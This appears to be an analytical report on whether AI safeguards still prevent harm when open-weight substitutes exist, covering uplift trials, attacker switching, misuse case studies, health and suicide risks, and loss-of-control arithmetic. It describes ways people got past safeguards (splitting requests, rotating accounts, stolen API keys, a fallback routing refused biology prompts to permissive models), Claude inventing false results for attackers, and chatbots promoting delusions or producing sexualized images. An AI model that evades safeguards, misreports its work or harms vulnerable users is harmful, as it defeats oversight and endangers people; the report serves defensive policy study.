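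Amazon then added safeguards against the radiological help, and a repeat of the test no longer found material uplift. This shows that the safeguards worked on Amazon's model, but not how much harm they prevent, because the participants could not turn to another model, whereas a real attacker could.

### One model against another

A 2026 Anthropic trial of Claude Mythos Preview came closer to the comparison that marginal-risk accounting needs. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure that was already in the scientific literature. Six people had only the internet, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve used Mythos Preview without safeguards. Graders checked each protocol for 18 flaws, any one of which would have made the procedure fail.

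People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. Because Opus 4.6 was a closed model, this gap is not a direct estimate of Mythos Preview's marginal uplift over open-weight models. Refusals by Opus 4.6 may also explain part of the gap, since Anthropic describes only the Mythos Preview group as using a version without safeguards.

The groups were also small enough for chance to matter. In an earlier trial, ten people using Opus 4.5, an older model, averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The older model may have been more useful, or the difference may have come from chance or from the earlier group having four days instead of three to spend its 16 hours. The best protocol from each of the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview groups had two critical failures, so no participant in either group produced a complete protocol.

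Anthropic's later tests are less informative about uplift over other models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant uplift in chemistry compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from disease, biologists paired with people skilled at using AI produced in 16 hours work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Every team had the model, so the comparison depends on the graders' estimates. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but again no team used a different model.

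### Cybersecurity

Assessing hacking risk depends less on human trials, because a model can carry out a whole simulated attack alone. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice, who used an open-source AI hacking framework, for almost a year. It compared the novice's results in a hacking competition with those of 29 people who had competed the year before. With one participant and no random assignment, the study cannot separate the effect of the AI from the novice's talent and persistence.

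*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied 58 people doing defensive work. With AI help, participants raised fewer false alarms about fraudulent emails and missed fewer network intrusions. These results are relevant to what defenders lose when a safeguard blocks their requests, but they don't show how much a model would help an attacker. Neither study compared attackers using a new closed model with attackers using an open-weight one.

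### What the trials leave unknown

None of the biology trials above had a separate group using an existing open-weight model, so they cannot show how much of a new model's help people could already get by downloading one. Evidence is especially scarce for open-weight developers' own models. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed one human uplift trial, by Anthropic, and none by the six other developers it examined, including the open-weight developers DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

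The existing trials can set a rough ceiling on a new model's advantage over an open-weight one. That advantage should usually be no larger than the new model's advantage over web search alone, because people with an open-weight model can search the web too. The Active Site trial suggests that mid-2025 models multiplied novices' success on a typical laboratory task by at most about 2.6 compared with web search alone. This ceiling could be too low if open-weight models misled novices so badly that they did worse than without them, and it does not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

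### A trial with three groups

A trial that measured marginal uplift directly would assign people at random to three groups, or "arms":

1. web search only;
2. web search and the best open-weight model, with its refusals removed;
3. web search and the new model, without safeguards.

The difference between the second and third arms is the marginal uplift, p − q. The difference between the first and second is the help people can already get. A fourth arm with both models would test GovAI's condition that a malicious user gains nothing from combining them.

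The researchers would have to decide whether to set up the open-weight model for participants. If they provide it on a website, they measure how useful it is to someone who already has it running. If participants have to install it themselves, some will fail, and the result will reflect both the model's quality and the difficulty of switching. The first design gives a cleaner estimate of q.

METR's account of the Active Site trial offers some encouragement about cost. The trial cost $1.9 million, most of it fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. But each arm also needs enough people. If the true success rates in two arms are x and y, the number needed in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

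7.85 × [x(1 − x) + y(1 − y)] / (x − y)²

Suppose that 10% of people succeed with web search, 25% with the open-weight model and 30% with the new one:

| Comparison | Success rates | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| New model and web search | 30% and 10% | 59 |
| Open-weight model and web search | 25% and 10% | 97 |
| New model and open-weight model | 30% and 25% | 1,248 |

A trial the size of Active Site's could easily detect the new model's advantage over web search. Detecting its advantage over the open-weight model would require almost 2,500 people across the two model arms. At Active Site's average cost per participant, that would be about $31 million, although the real figure should be lower because much of the cost is fixed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal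 claims, which would raise the requirement to about 4,200 people across the two arms.

A smaller trial could easily mislead. With 75 people per arm and observed success rates of 25% and 30%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −9 to +19 percentage points. A developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" between the models even if its own were far more useful. A developer that claims the open-weight model is an equal substitute should have to rule out an advantage for its own model above some stated size. If the true success rate were 25% with both models, ruling out a five-point advantage would take nearly 1,200 people per arm.

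Grading partial progress reduces these sample sizes. For example, suppose the number of critical failures in protocols like those in Anthropic's virology trial has a standard deviation of about two. Detecting an average difference of one failure would then take about 63 people per arm. But a protocol fails whether it has six critical failures or four, so a better average grade may not mean that more people would succeed.

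Researchers could also have each person work with both models, so that differences in talent matter less. They would need to vary which model comes first, because people learn from their first attempt. In Amazon's trial, everyone who revised a plan did so with the model, so some of the improvement could have come from a second day to think.

Participants who break the rules also make differences between groups harder to detect. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's control group admitted to occasionally using AI. If a tenth of the open-weight group secretly used the new model instead, the measured difference would shrink by a tenth, and the researchers would need about 23% more people to detect it.

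Time may be the hardest problem. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and four leading models came out during that time. Participants got access to two new models partway through, which kept the trial realistic but made it harder to say which model the result applied to. A three-arm trial would have to fix both models at the start, and a better open-weight model might appear before the trial ended. METR's account proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model.

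## Who actually switches when a safeguard blocks them?

Researchers in an uplift trial give each participant a model, but a person blocked by a safeguard has to find another model, get it working and decide that the task is still worth the effort. No developer appears to have published a measured switching rate, so estimates have to rely on indirect evidence, much of it about people whom developers caught.

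### What keeps a blocked user from switching

Many blocked users won't know which of thousands of other models would help them, because they learn from a refusal only that this product won't help with this request. A developer that relaxed its safeguards could accidentally remove this obstacle. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers might then discover that its model is more helpful than the ones they already knew about.

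Some of those who do know lack the hardware. A model's parameters have to fit in a computer's memory. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up some 500 gigabytes even at four bits each, while a good consumer graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes. Smaller models fit on a home computer but are usually worse. Users also need some skill to choose a retrained copy that no longer refuses, install the software that runs it and notice when its answers are wrong.

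Switching to a weaker model reduces the chance of success most on long tasks. If a model completes each step with probability s and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability sⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes a five-step task 95% of the time, and one that gets 96% right finishes it 82% of the time. Over 32 steps, the length of AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones, the success rates are 72% and 27%. Real models can retry, which narrows the gap. Still, someone who wants a short script loses much less by switching than someone who wants a model to carry out a whole intrusion.

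People who leave a product also lose the tools built around it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had used Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's model edit files and run commands on the user's computer. A substitute model can only give advice unless it has a similar program.

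The share of blocked users who switch to a substitute is the product of the shares who get past each obstacle. Suppose that 60% of blocked users know of a substitute, 80% of those decide to try it, and 70% of those complete the set-up. The switching rate is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 34%, even though no single obstacle stops more than 40% of the people who reach it. If a website makes the set-up trivial and 95% complete it, the switching rate rises to about 46%.

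### What removes the obstacles

Hosting companies run open-weight models on their own machines and sell access through a website or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Customers don't have to supply the hardware or do most of the set-up. Many of these companies accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's or Anthropic's service, so a customer can keep a familiar coding tool and change little more than the address it contacts. Ordinary criminals can afford the prices, as the tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 showed.

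Free software can also replace some of what a commercial product supplies. For example, PentAGI, which anyone can download, lets a model work through the stages of an attack by itself. Several of the operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) ran on such software or modified versions of it.

An intermediary can remove the remaining obstacles to switching for many people at once. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to change how well it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. The platform's developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned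 the accounts, the developer began routing biology prompts to more permissive models and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude.

One programmer had made the switch for all the scientists, so they didn't need to know of a substitute, install it or even notice the change. A survey of their technical skills would therefore have badly underestimated how many of them switched.

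Hosted access has drawbacks for a malicious user. The hosting company filters and records requests and can close accounts. The seller may also be dishonest. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their credentials. Hosting also doesn't make the model better at long tasks.

### Three kinds of user

How much an obstacle matters depends on who faces it, and developers are often vague about which attackers they have in mind. James Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Three of them, Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, described no attacker for either hacking or weapons of mass destruction. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them. The company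 Magic was unusually specific, and one of the attackers it described was a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing.

Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. The list is meant for planning evaluations, but it also helps estimate who will switch. Attackers with technical skill and their own infrastructure can run an open-weight model privately. Attackers who know the field can correct a weaker model's mistakes, which raises q, their chance of success with the substitute. In an organization, one member can set up a model for everyone else, and a patient group can wait for the next open release.

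All six attributes describe what attackers can do, but they don't directly measure how much attackers want the result, which determines whether a blocked person looks for a second model.

Zhang also describes a five-level scale from the research organization RAND, which created it to assess who might steal a model's weights. It runs from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. The second level is a single proficient person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. For estimating a safeguard's value, three broader groups are a reasonable start:

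| Group | Likely switching rate | Quality needed |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists, who act because a tool is at hand | Low, unless a substitute is just as convenient | Often low |
| Organized criminals | High when the crime pays | Enough to make a profit, since they can repeat cheap attempts |
| Determined experts and state groups | High, and they may use several models at once | High for the hardest steps, low for routine ones |

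These entries are judgments rather than measurements. Commey groups organized criminals and state agencies as sophisticated adversaries, but they probably need different levels of quality from a model. Against a state group, the safeguard's value depends almost entirely on whether the substitute can do the hard part of the task. A good open-weight model may reduce a safeguard's value most against criminals, since they are willing to switch and don't need the best model.

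A developer can't sort its users into these groups by skill alone. Guru and colleagues gave each banned account a risk score that covered the user's technical sophistication, their apparent intent, what the model could contribute and the likely damage. Sophistication correlated at only 0.28 with the other parts of the score, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in them. Claude graded skill from each user's prompts and tools, and errors in that grading would weaken the correlation. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that the users who get dangerous help are mostly experts who would have managed without it.

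### The Grok images

The largest recorded case of opportunistic misuse involved sexualized images of real people. Tools for making such images had existed for years, but at the end of 2025 one became part of a popular social network.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, which xAI owns. The Independent reports that from December 29, users could use Grok to alter real photos. They could ask it to undress someone or put them in a bikini, and the account would post the result publicly. On December 31, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest rose sharply.

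*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *New York Times*, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Both figures come from Tweet Binder, which collects posts on X.

To estimate how many of the images were sexualized, the reporters ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualized images of women. Nobody published a matching count for the earlier nine days, but even if all 311,762 images from that period had been sexualized, the number of sexualized images would still have risen almost sixfold.

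The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, used a broader definition that covered men and children as well as women, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them were sexualized, which scales up to about 3 million out of 4.6 million. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, from which the center estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

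Other counts vary with the dates and the definition. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud found that 53% of 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1 showed people in minimal clothing. TechSpot reports that a researcher put the share of sexualized images at 85%. According to Indicator, the company Copyleaks gave what it called a conservative estimate of roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on December 31. The center's total works out to about 190 a minute, but it covers the peak of the surge and includes images whose subjects may have agreed to them.

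On January 8 (January 9 according to The Independent), X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week, X barred requests to show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

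For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The totals aren't equivalent, because a video takes more work than a still picture and the forum's material was more explicit. But the difference in scale suggests that most people who used Grok this way would never have sought out a specialized site. The case is therefore better evidence about N, the number of people who attempt something harmful, than about the switching rate.

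The case cannot show how much of the surge weak safeguards caused, because the new feature, Musk's post and the publicity all came within days of each other. The counts are of images, so a small number of users may have made a large share. The fall after January 8 doesn't give a switching rate either, because the public count would have dropped whether people gave up, lost interest or moved to the private app. The lesson also applies less to harder tasks. Undressing someone with Grok took one sentence and gave an immediate result, whereas a person who idly asks for help with a cyberattack would still have most of the work to do.

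### What attackers do when a developer stops them

Attackers with far more resources have also preferred a convenient closed product. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. Claude then did 80–90% of the tactical work, mostly with free hacking tools, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also invented some results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its reports.

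A group like this could presumably have run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no company could watch it. It used Claude instead, and Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and banned the group's accounts over the next ten days. Claude must have offered something the group valued more than secrecy, whether better performance on long tasks or the tools around the model. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, so the group might choose differently today.

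Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers in it responded to refusals and bans in several ways:

- They reworded or divided the request. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into small pieces.
- They opened new accounts. A producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29, and the operator of the biology platform was back within days of the ban.
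- They stole access. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organizations entirely on other customers' API keys, the codes that identify a paying user.
- They used a weaker model from the same company. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals ended up on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models block such work.
- They used another company's model, as the biology platform did.
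- They ran a model themselves. A Chinese military researcher used a self-hosted model alongside Claude to build software for targeting air defenses.

Only the last three involve a different model. Many of these people went to considerable trouble to stay with the one they had. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased version of Claude. They would have had less reason to go to such trouble if they had thought a free model was just as good. Stolen keys are weaker evidence, however, because an attacker might want one even if the models were equal, to get free computing and make the activity look like someone else's.

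The bird flu case comes closest to showing a safeguard's effect directly. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the two weaker models over several weeks. Anthropic judged that they gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model would have given. But Anthropic could not see whether the researcher took the harder questions to another company. The case also shows that a developer's own older models can be substitutes, which a comparison with only competitors' models would leave out.

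Some attackers combined models. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the studio's human workers, and a third model made the profile pictures. The case is a real example of the benefit that Williams and colleagues had predicted from using several models.

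Banning an account may also come too late. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on locally installed models. Anthropic's ban ended the engineering help the consultant was getting from Claude but left the system running.

OpenAI and Google have seen similar behavior. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI wrote that attackers were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster. One Chinese-language group that used ChatGPT for phishing also asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight.

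Google's Threat Intelligence Group gave firmer evidence in its November 2025 *AI Threat Tracker*. The Russian state group APT28 had attacked Ukraine with malware that sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight Alibaba model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. The model wrote commands for gathering information and copying documents from the victim's computer. The task was simple and the model was fairly small, with 32 billion parameters, so a state group evidently doesn't need the best model for every step.

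### What a developer cannot see

Google learned about the Qwen malware by examining the malware itself. A developer that looked only at its own accounts would not have found it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only how people used Claude, and any company's records have the same limit.

Suppose a developer blocks 100 malicious users, and 20 return under new accounts and get caught again. The other 80 disappear. They may all have given up or may all be using an open-weight model, and the developer's records would look the same either way. Attackers who ran a private model from the start would not appear among the 100 at all. Readers therefore can't infer how often attackers use closed models from how prominent those models are in these reports.

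The published cases are also a selected subset of the users developers catch. Guru and colleagues chose 832 accounts that Anthropic had enough detail on to classify the techniques used. Anthropic says the cases in the September report are its most notable and novel, and are not typical. Careless attackers are probably overrepresented, since they are easier to catch.

Companies can detect some switching by sharing information about misuse. After OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, Anthropic found an operation that produced fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Such tips help when someone moves between two closed models, but no company can send one about a model running on a private computer.

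### Lambert's reassessment

One way around this blind spot is to look at the harm itself. If many attackers were switching, attacks should increase after a capable open-weight model appears. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued along these lines in the autumn of 2026. By then, GLM-5.3 had matched the hacking ability that caused alarm when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Its weights had been public for over a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had become freely available in April, though he thought this would have accelerated an existing rise in attacks.

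"Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, followed within weeks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. He also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability rather than a disaster. Part of his case is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build an attack on Firefox, but a real attacker would still have needed to lure people to a malicious website.

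The events of October don't settle the question. More disclosures can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, and the totals don't show which models anyone used. There were also thefts from cryptocurrency companies that month, but Lambert himself considers these a poor indicator because they have always been common. A month or two is also a short time for attackers to adopt a new model and for victims to notice and report the damage.

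If Lambert is right that little extra harm followed, it could be because few attackers switched to GLM-5.3, in which case the safeguards on closed models may still be holding many of them back. Or many attackers may have switched and achieved little, which would suggest that the capability is less dangerous than people feared and that the safeguards prevent little harm. A count of attacks can't distinguish these explanations, but a developer would have more reason to keep a classifier under the first and to remove it under the second.

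### Evidence from other crimes

Criminologists have studied the same problem for decades as displacement. If a city installs cameras in one car park, thieves may move to the next. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for instance to another place, time, target or method. They found displacement in 26% of these observations and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond what the measure directly protected, in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime that moved to nearby areas was generally smaller than the amount prevented.

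The 26% is a share of observations, not of offenders who switched, so it can't be used as d in the formula. The broader finding is that blocking an easy opportunity often reduces the total number of incidents, because many people don't go on to the next one. That probably applies to opportunists who misuse AI, but it applies less well to organized groups. A thief who moves to another street faces new risks each time, whereas one programmer can set up an unguarded model and share it with thousands of people. Evaluators can also miss crime that moves somewhere they didn't look, and AI developers have much the same problem.

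"Booter" services are a closer comparison. For a few tens of dollars a month, they let customers with little technical skill knock a website or a rival gamer offline by flooding it with traffic. Customers can find another service online in minutes. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Ben Collier and colleagues measured attacks before and after several police operations. Closing a single service reduced attacks significantly but briefly. An FBI operation in December 2018, which targeted many services at once and included arrests, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

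A later international operation began in December 2022. Anh Vu and colleagues, in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), found that over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back under new addresses, typically within a day, but attracted 80–90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most, and a second wave of seizures achieved little.

Booter customers resemble the less skilled users whom AI safeguards block, and their behavior suggests that even a trivial obstacle, such as having to learn a new web address, can hold people back for a while. But a site seizure comes with a threat of arrest, which may frighten customers away, and a chatbot's refusal usually doesn't. On the other hand, a classifier keeps blocking people every day, whereas the police seize a site once. The effect on booter customers was short-lived, so a developer that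 tracked blocked AI users for only a week might find a low switching rate that no longer held two months later, once those users had learned where else to go.

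## Which harms grow even when a perfect substitute exists?

People who argue for dropping a safeguard assume that a fixed number of people want harmful help, and that each will get it from one model or another. If so, and a perfect substitute is available, the safeguard only changes which model they use. The assumption fails for opportunists, who misuse a model because it is at hand. Williams and colleagues point out that it also fails for harms that nobody seeks, such as accidents and AI systems that escape human control.

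### Accidents

A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain wants good advice, so if it correctly tells them to go to a hospital, they have no reason to look for another chatbot that would tell them to wait. The switching rate is close to zero, so the availability of a worse chatbot hardly reduces the value of this one's safeguards. Williams and colleagues give three examples of harms that grow with the number of people exposed: bad health advice, help with suicide attempts, and "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions linked to chatbot use.

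The number of people exposed can be very large. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, according to *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), so these shares would be about 1.35 million and 630,000 people a week. The estimates are uncertain, and they count people who show signs of distress, not people the chatbot harmed. OpenAI also estimates that new safeguards cut the rate of inadequate answers about suicide and self-harm by 65%. ChatGPT's users got that benefit regardless of how other companies' chatbots behaved.

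Suppose one chatbot has 100 million weekly users and another has 5 million, and that 0.15% of each group show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose also a chatbot with strong safeguards gives a dangerous answer to 1% of these people, and one with weak safeguards to 5%. The table shows how many people would get a dangerous answer each week.

| Safeguards | Large product | Small product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
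| Both strong | 1,500 | 75 | 1,575 |
| Weak on the small product only | 1,500 | 375 | 1,875 |
| Weak on both | 7,500 | 375 | 7,875 |

If the large company lowers its safeguards to match the small company's, 6,000 more people a week get a dangerous answer. The increase would be the same if the small product did not exist. The small company's weak safeguards add only 300 people a week, because it has a twentieth as many users.

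Real products differ widely in how often they behave harmfully. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated conversations in which an AI model played users in a suicidal crisis. They counted harmful behaviors, such as validating hopelessness. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 12 to 17.4 per conversation, depending on the configuration, compared with 12 for xAI's Grok 4.3, 2.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Another AI model, made by OpenAI, graded the answers. Experts checked the definitions it applied but not its individual grades.

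A chatbot with weak safeguards can be popular, as Grok was in January 2026, when it had 17.8% of the US chatbot market. If a competitor copied Grok's weaker safeguards, its own users would be worse off, even though millions of people already use a less careful chatbot.

Harm depends on how long people spend with a chatbot as well as how many people use it. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave models real conversation histories from 18 people who had reported psychological harm. The share of replies with delusion-promoting behavior ranged from 11% for GPT-5.4 mini to 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. Adding 350 earlier messages to the history raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%. A safeguard that works in a short test may therefore fail for the people who use a product most.

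Health advice follows the same pattern. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies in one test. The choice of product matters here too. In *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, reviewers had safety concerns about 15% of ChatGPT's answers and 62.5% of Gemini's to the same 40 questions.

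One reply is that few studies have measured the resulting injuries. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* found a lack of direct evidence on whether wrong AI advice leads to delayed treatment, hospitalization or death. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* examines 185 reports of mental health harm, but because people chose to submit them, the reports cannot show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

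People without a chatbot also make mistakes. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through medical scenarios with an older chatbot or with any source they liked. Those with a chatbot identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. A mediocre chatbot may therefore do little harm compared with a web search. That is relevant to whether to offer the chatbot but not to whether to keep its safeguards.

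Defenders of the marginal-risk argument have a better reply: they mean deliberate, catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's clause refers to "severe harm" and Meta's threshold to a "catastrophic outcome". No company has proposed to stop showing crisis hotlines because Replika is less careful. This reply succeeds as a defense of the written policies, but it fails if a company applies the argument to its safeguards in general or cuts a monitoring team that also looks for users in distress.

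Some vulnerable users may also leave a product because of its safeguards, for instance if they are attached to a chatbot that becomes more distant. Suppose they move to a companion app that gives dangerous answers to 15% of people at risk. If stronger safeguards cut the original product's rate from 5% to 1%, as in the example, fewer people at risk would receive dangerous answers overall unless more than about 29% of them moved to the app.

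### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A developer's risky system adds to this risk even if a rival already has a similar one, because either system could fail.

Williams and colleagues imagine two systems, each with a 1% chance of causing such an event. If the chances are independent, the probability that neither does is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so the probability that at least one does is 1.99%, almost double the risk from one system. With ten such systems, it would be 9.6%.

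The same arithmetic gives the value of a safeguard against loss of control. If the rival's system has a chance r of causing the event, and the developer's own has a chance u without the safeguard and g with it, the safeguard lowers the total probability by

(1 − r)(u − g)

Suppose the rival's chance is 1% and the safeguard cuts the developer's own chance from 1% to 0.1%. The safeguard then lowers the total chance by 0.891 percentage points, compared with 0.9 without the rival. The equally dangerous rival therefore removes only a hundredth of the safeguard's value here, whereas a perfect substitute can remove all of a misuse safeguard's value.

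The rival matters more when r is large. In a comment on *Marginal Risk is BS*, a blog post that attacks the concept, a reader imagines developers who are each 80% likely to build an AI capable of killing everyone. Each has only a 10% chance of making its AI safe enough, and the first to build one decides the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The post's author accepted the correction but noted that adding the risks together is more accurate when they are small. The example is a valid reply to the claim that every new developer adds an equal share of risk, but it isn't very reassuring, since the added risk is small only because catastrophe was already likely.

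Independence is also doubtful, because companies build their models in similar ways. If both systems have the same hidden flaw, they may fail together:

| How the two failures are related | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Always together | 1% | 1% |

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors become more alike as models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures should not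 go into the table, because a wrong answer to a test question is very different from an escape, but they are a reason not to assume that models fail independently.

If two AI systems each had a 1% chance of failing and always failed together, adding the second would not raise the chance of at least one failure, which supports the marginal-risk argument. However, a double failure would be a hundred times as likely as if the systems failed independently, and it might be harder to contain. Safeguards can also make the systems less likely to fail together, since a developer that monitors its system closely may catch a flaw that its rival misses.

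Interaction between the systems would raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models could amplify each other's harmful behavior or exchange code. If running both systems created a further, independent 0.5% chance of disaster, the total risk would rise from 1.99% to about 2.48%. Nobody has a sound estimate of this added risk or of the original 1% risk.

The reply that the argument covers only deliberate misuse is weaker here. OpenAI's clause applies to every dangerous capability its framework tracks, including AI self-improvement, which could make a system harder to control. Companies may have few safeguards against loss of control to relax, though. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that these measures were "vastly underdeveloped" and that companies mostly described open research questions. Companies might therefore use a rival's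 carelessness more as an excuse not to build these safeguards than as a reason to remove them.

### Combined use

Deliberate misuse can also grow when a second model becomes available, if the two have different strengths. This is why GovAI doubted that a malicious user would gain nothing from having both. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that combining models enabled more misuse than using any of them alone.

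Later evidence confirms that attackers use several models, but not that this makes them more successful. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding attackers who appeared to use more than one model. By February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) was warning that attackers might use different models at different points in an operation. They might do this because the combination works better, to save money, or because one company has banned their account. The reports don't compare the results with what the same attacker could have done with one model.

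The best reply is that a second model adds nothing if the substitute is already good enough at every part of a task. This is true for simple tasks, and it may become true for harder ones as open-weight models improve. But a developer would have to show that the substitute alone does as well as the substitute and the developer's model together. Equal average scores don't show this, because two models can have the same average but different weaknesses.

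### Lost visibility

Two equally capable models can lead to different amounts of harm if one is closed and the other runs on a private computer. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that only the closed model's developer can see who is using it for what. This gives the developer a chance to warn the victims or the police.

Outsiders do find some misuse of open models. The OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) reports that researchers at the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found criminals exploiting thousands of these models for scams, phishing and other crimes, but the models' developers had no accounts to ban.

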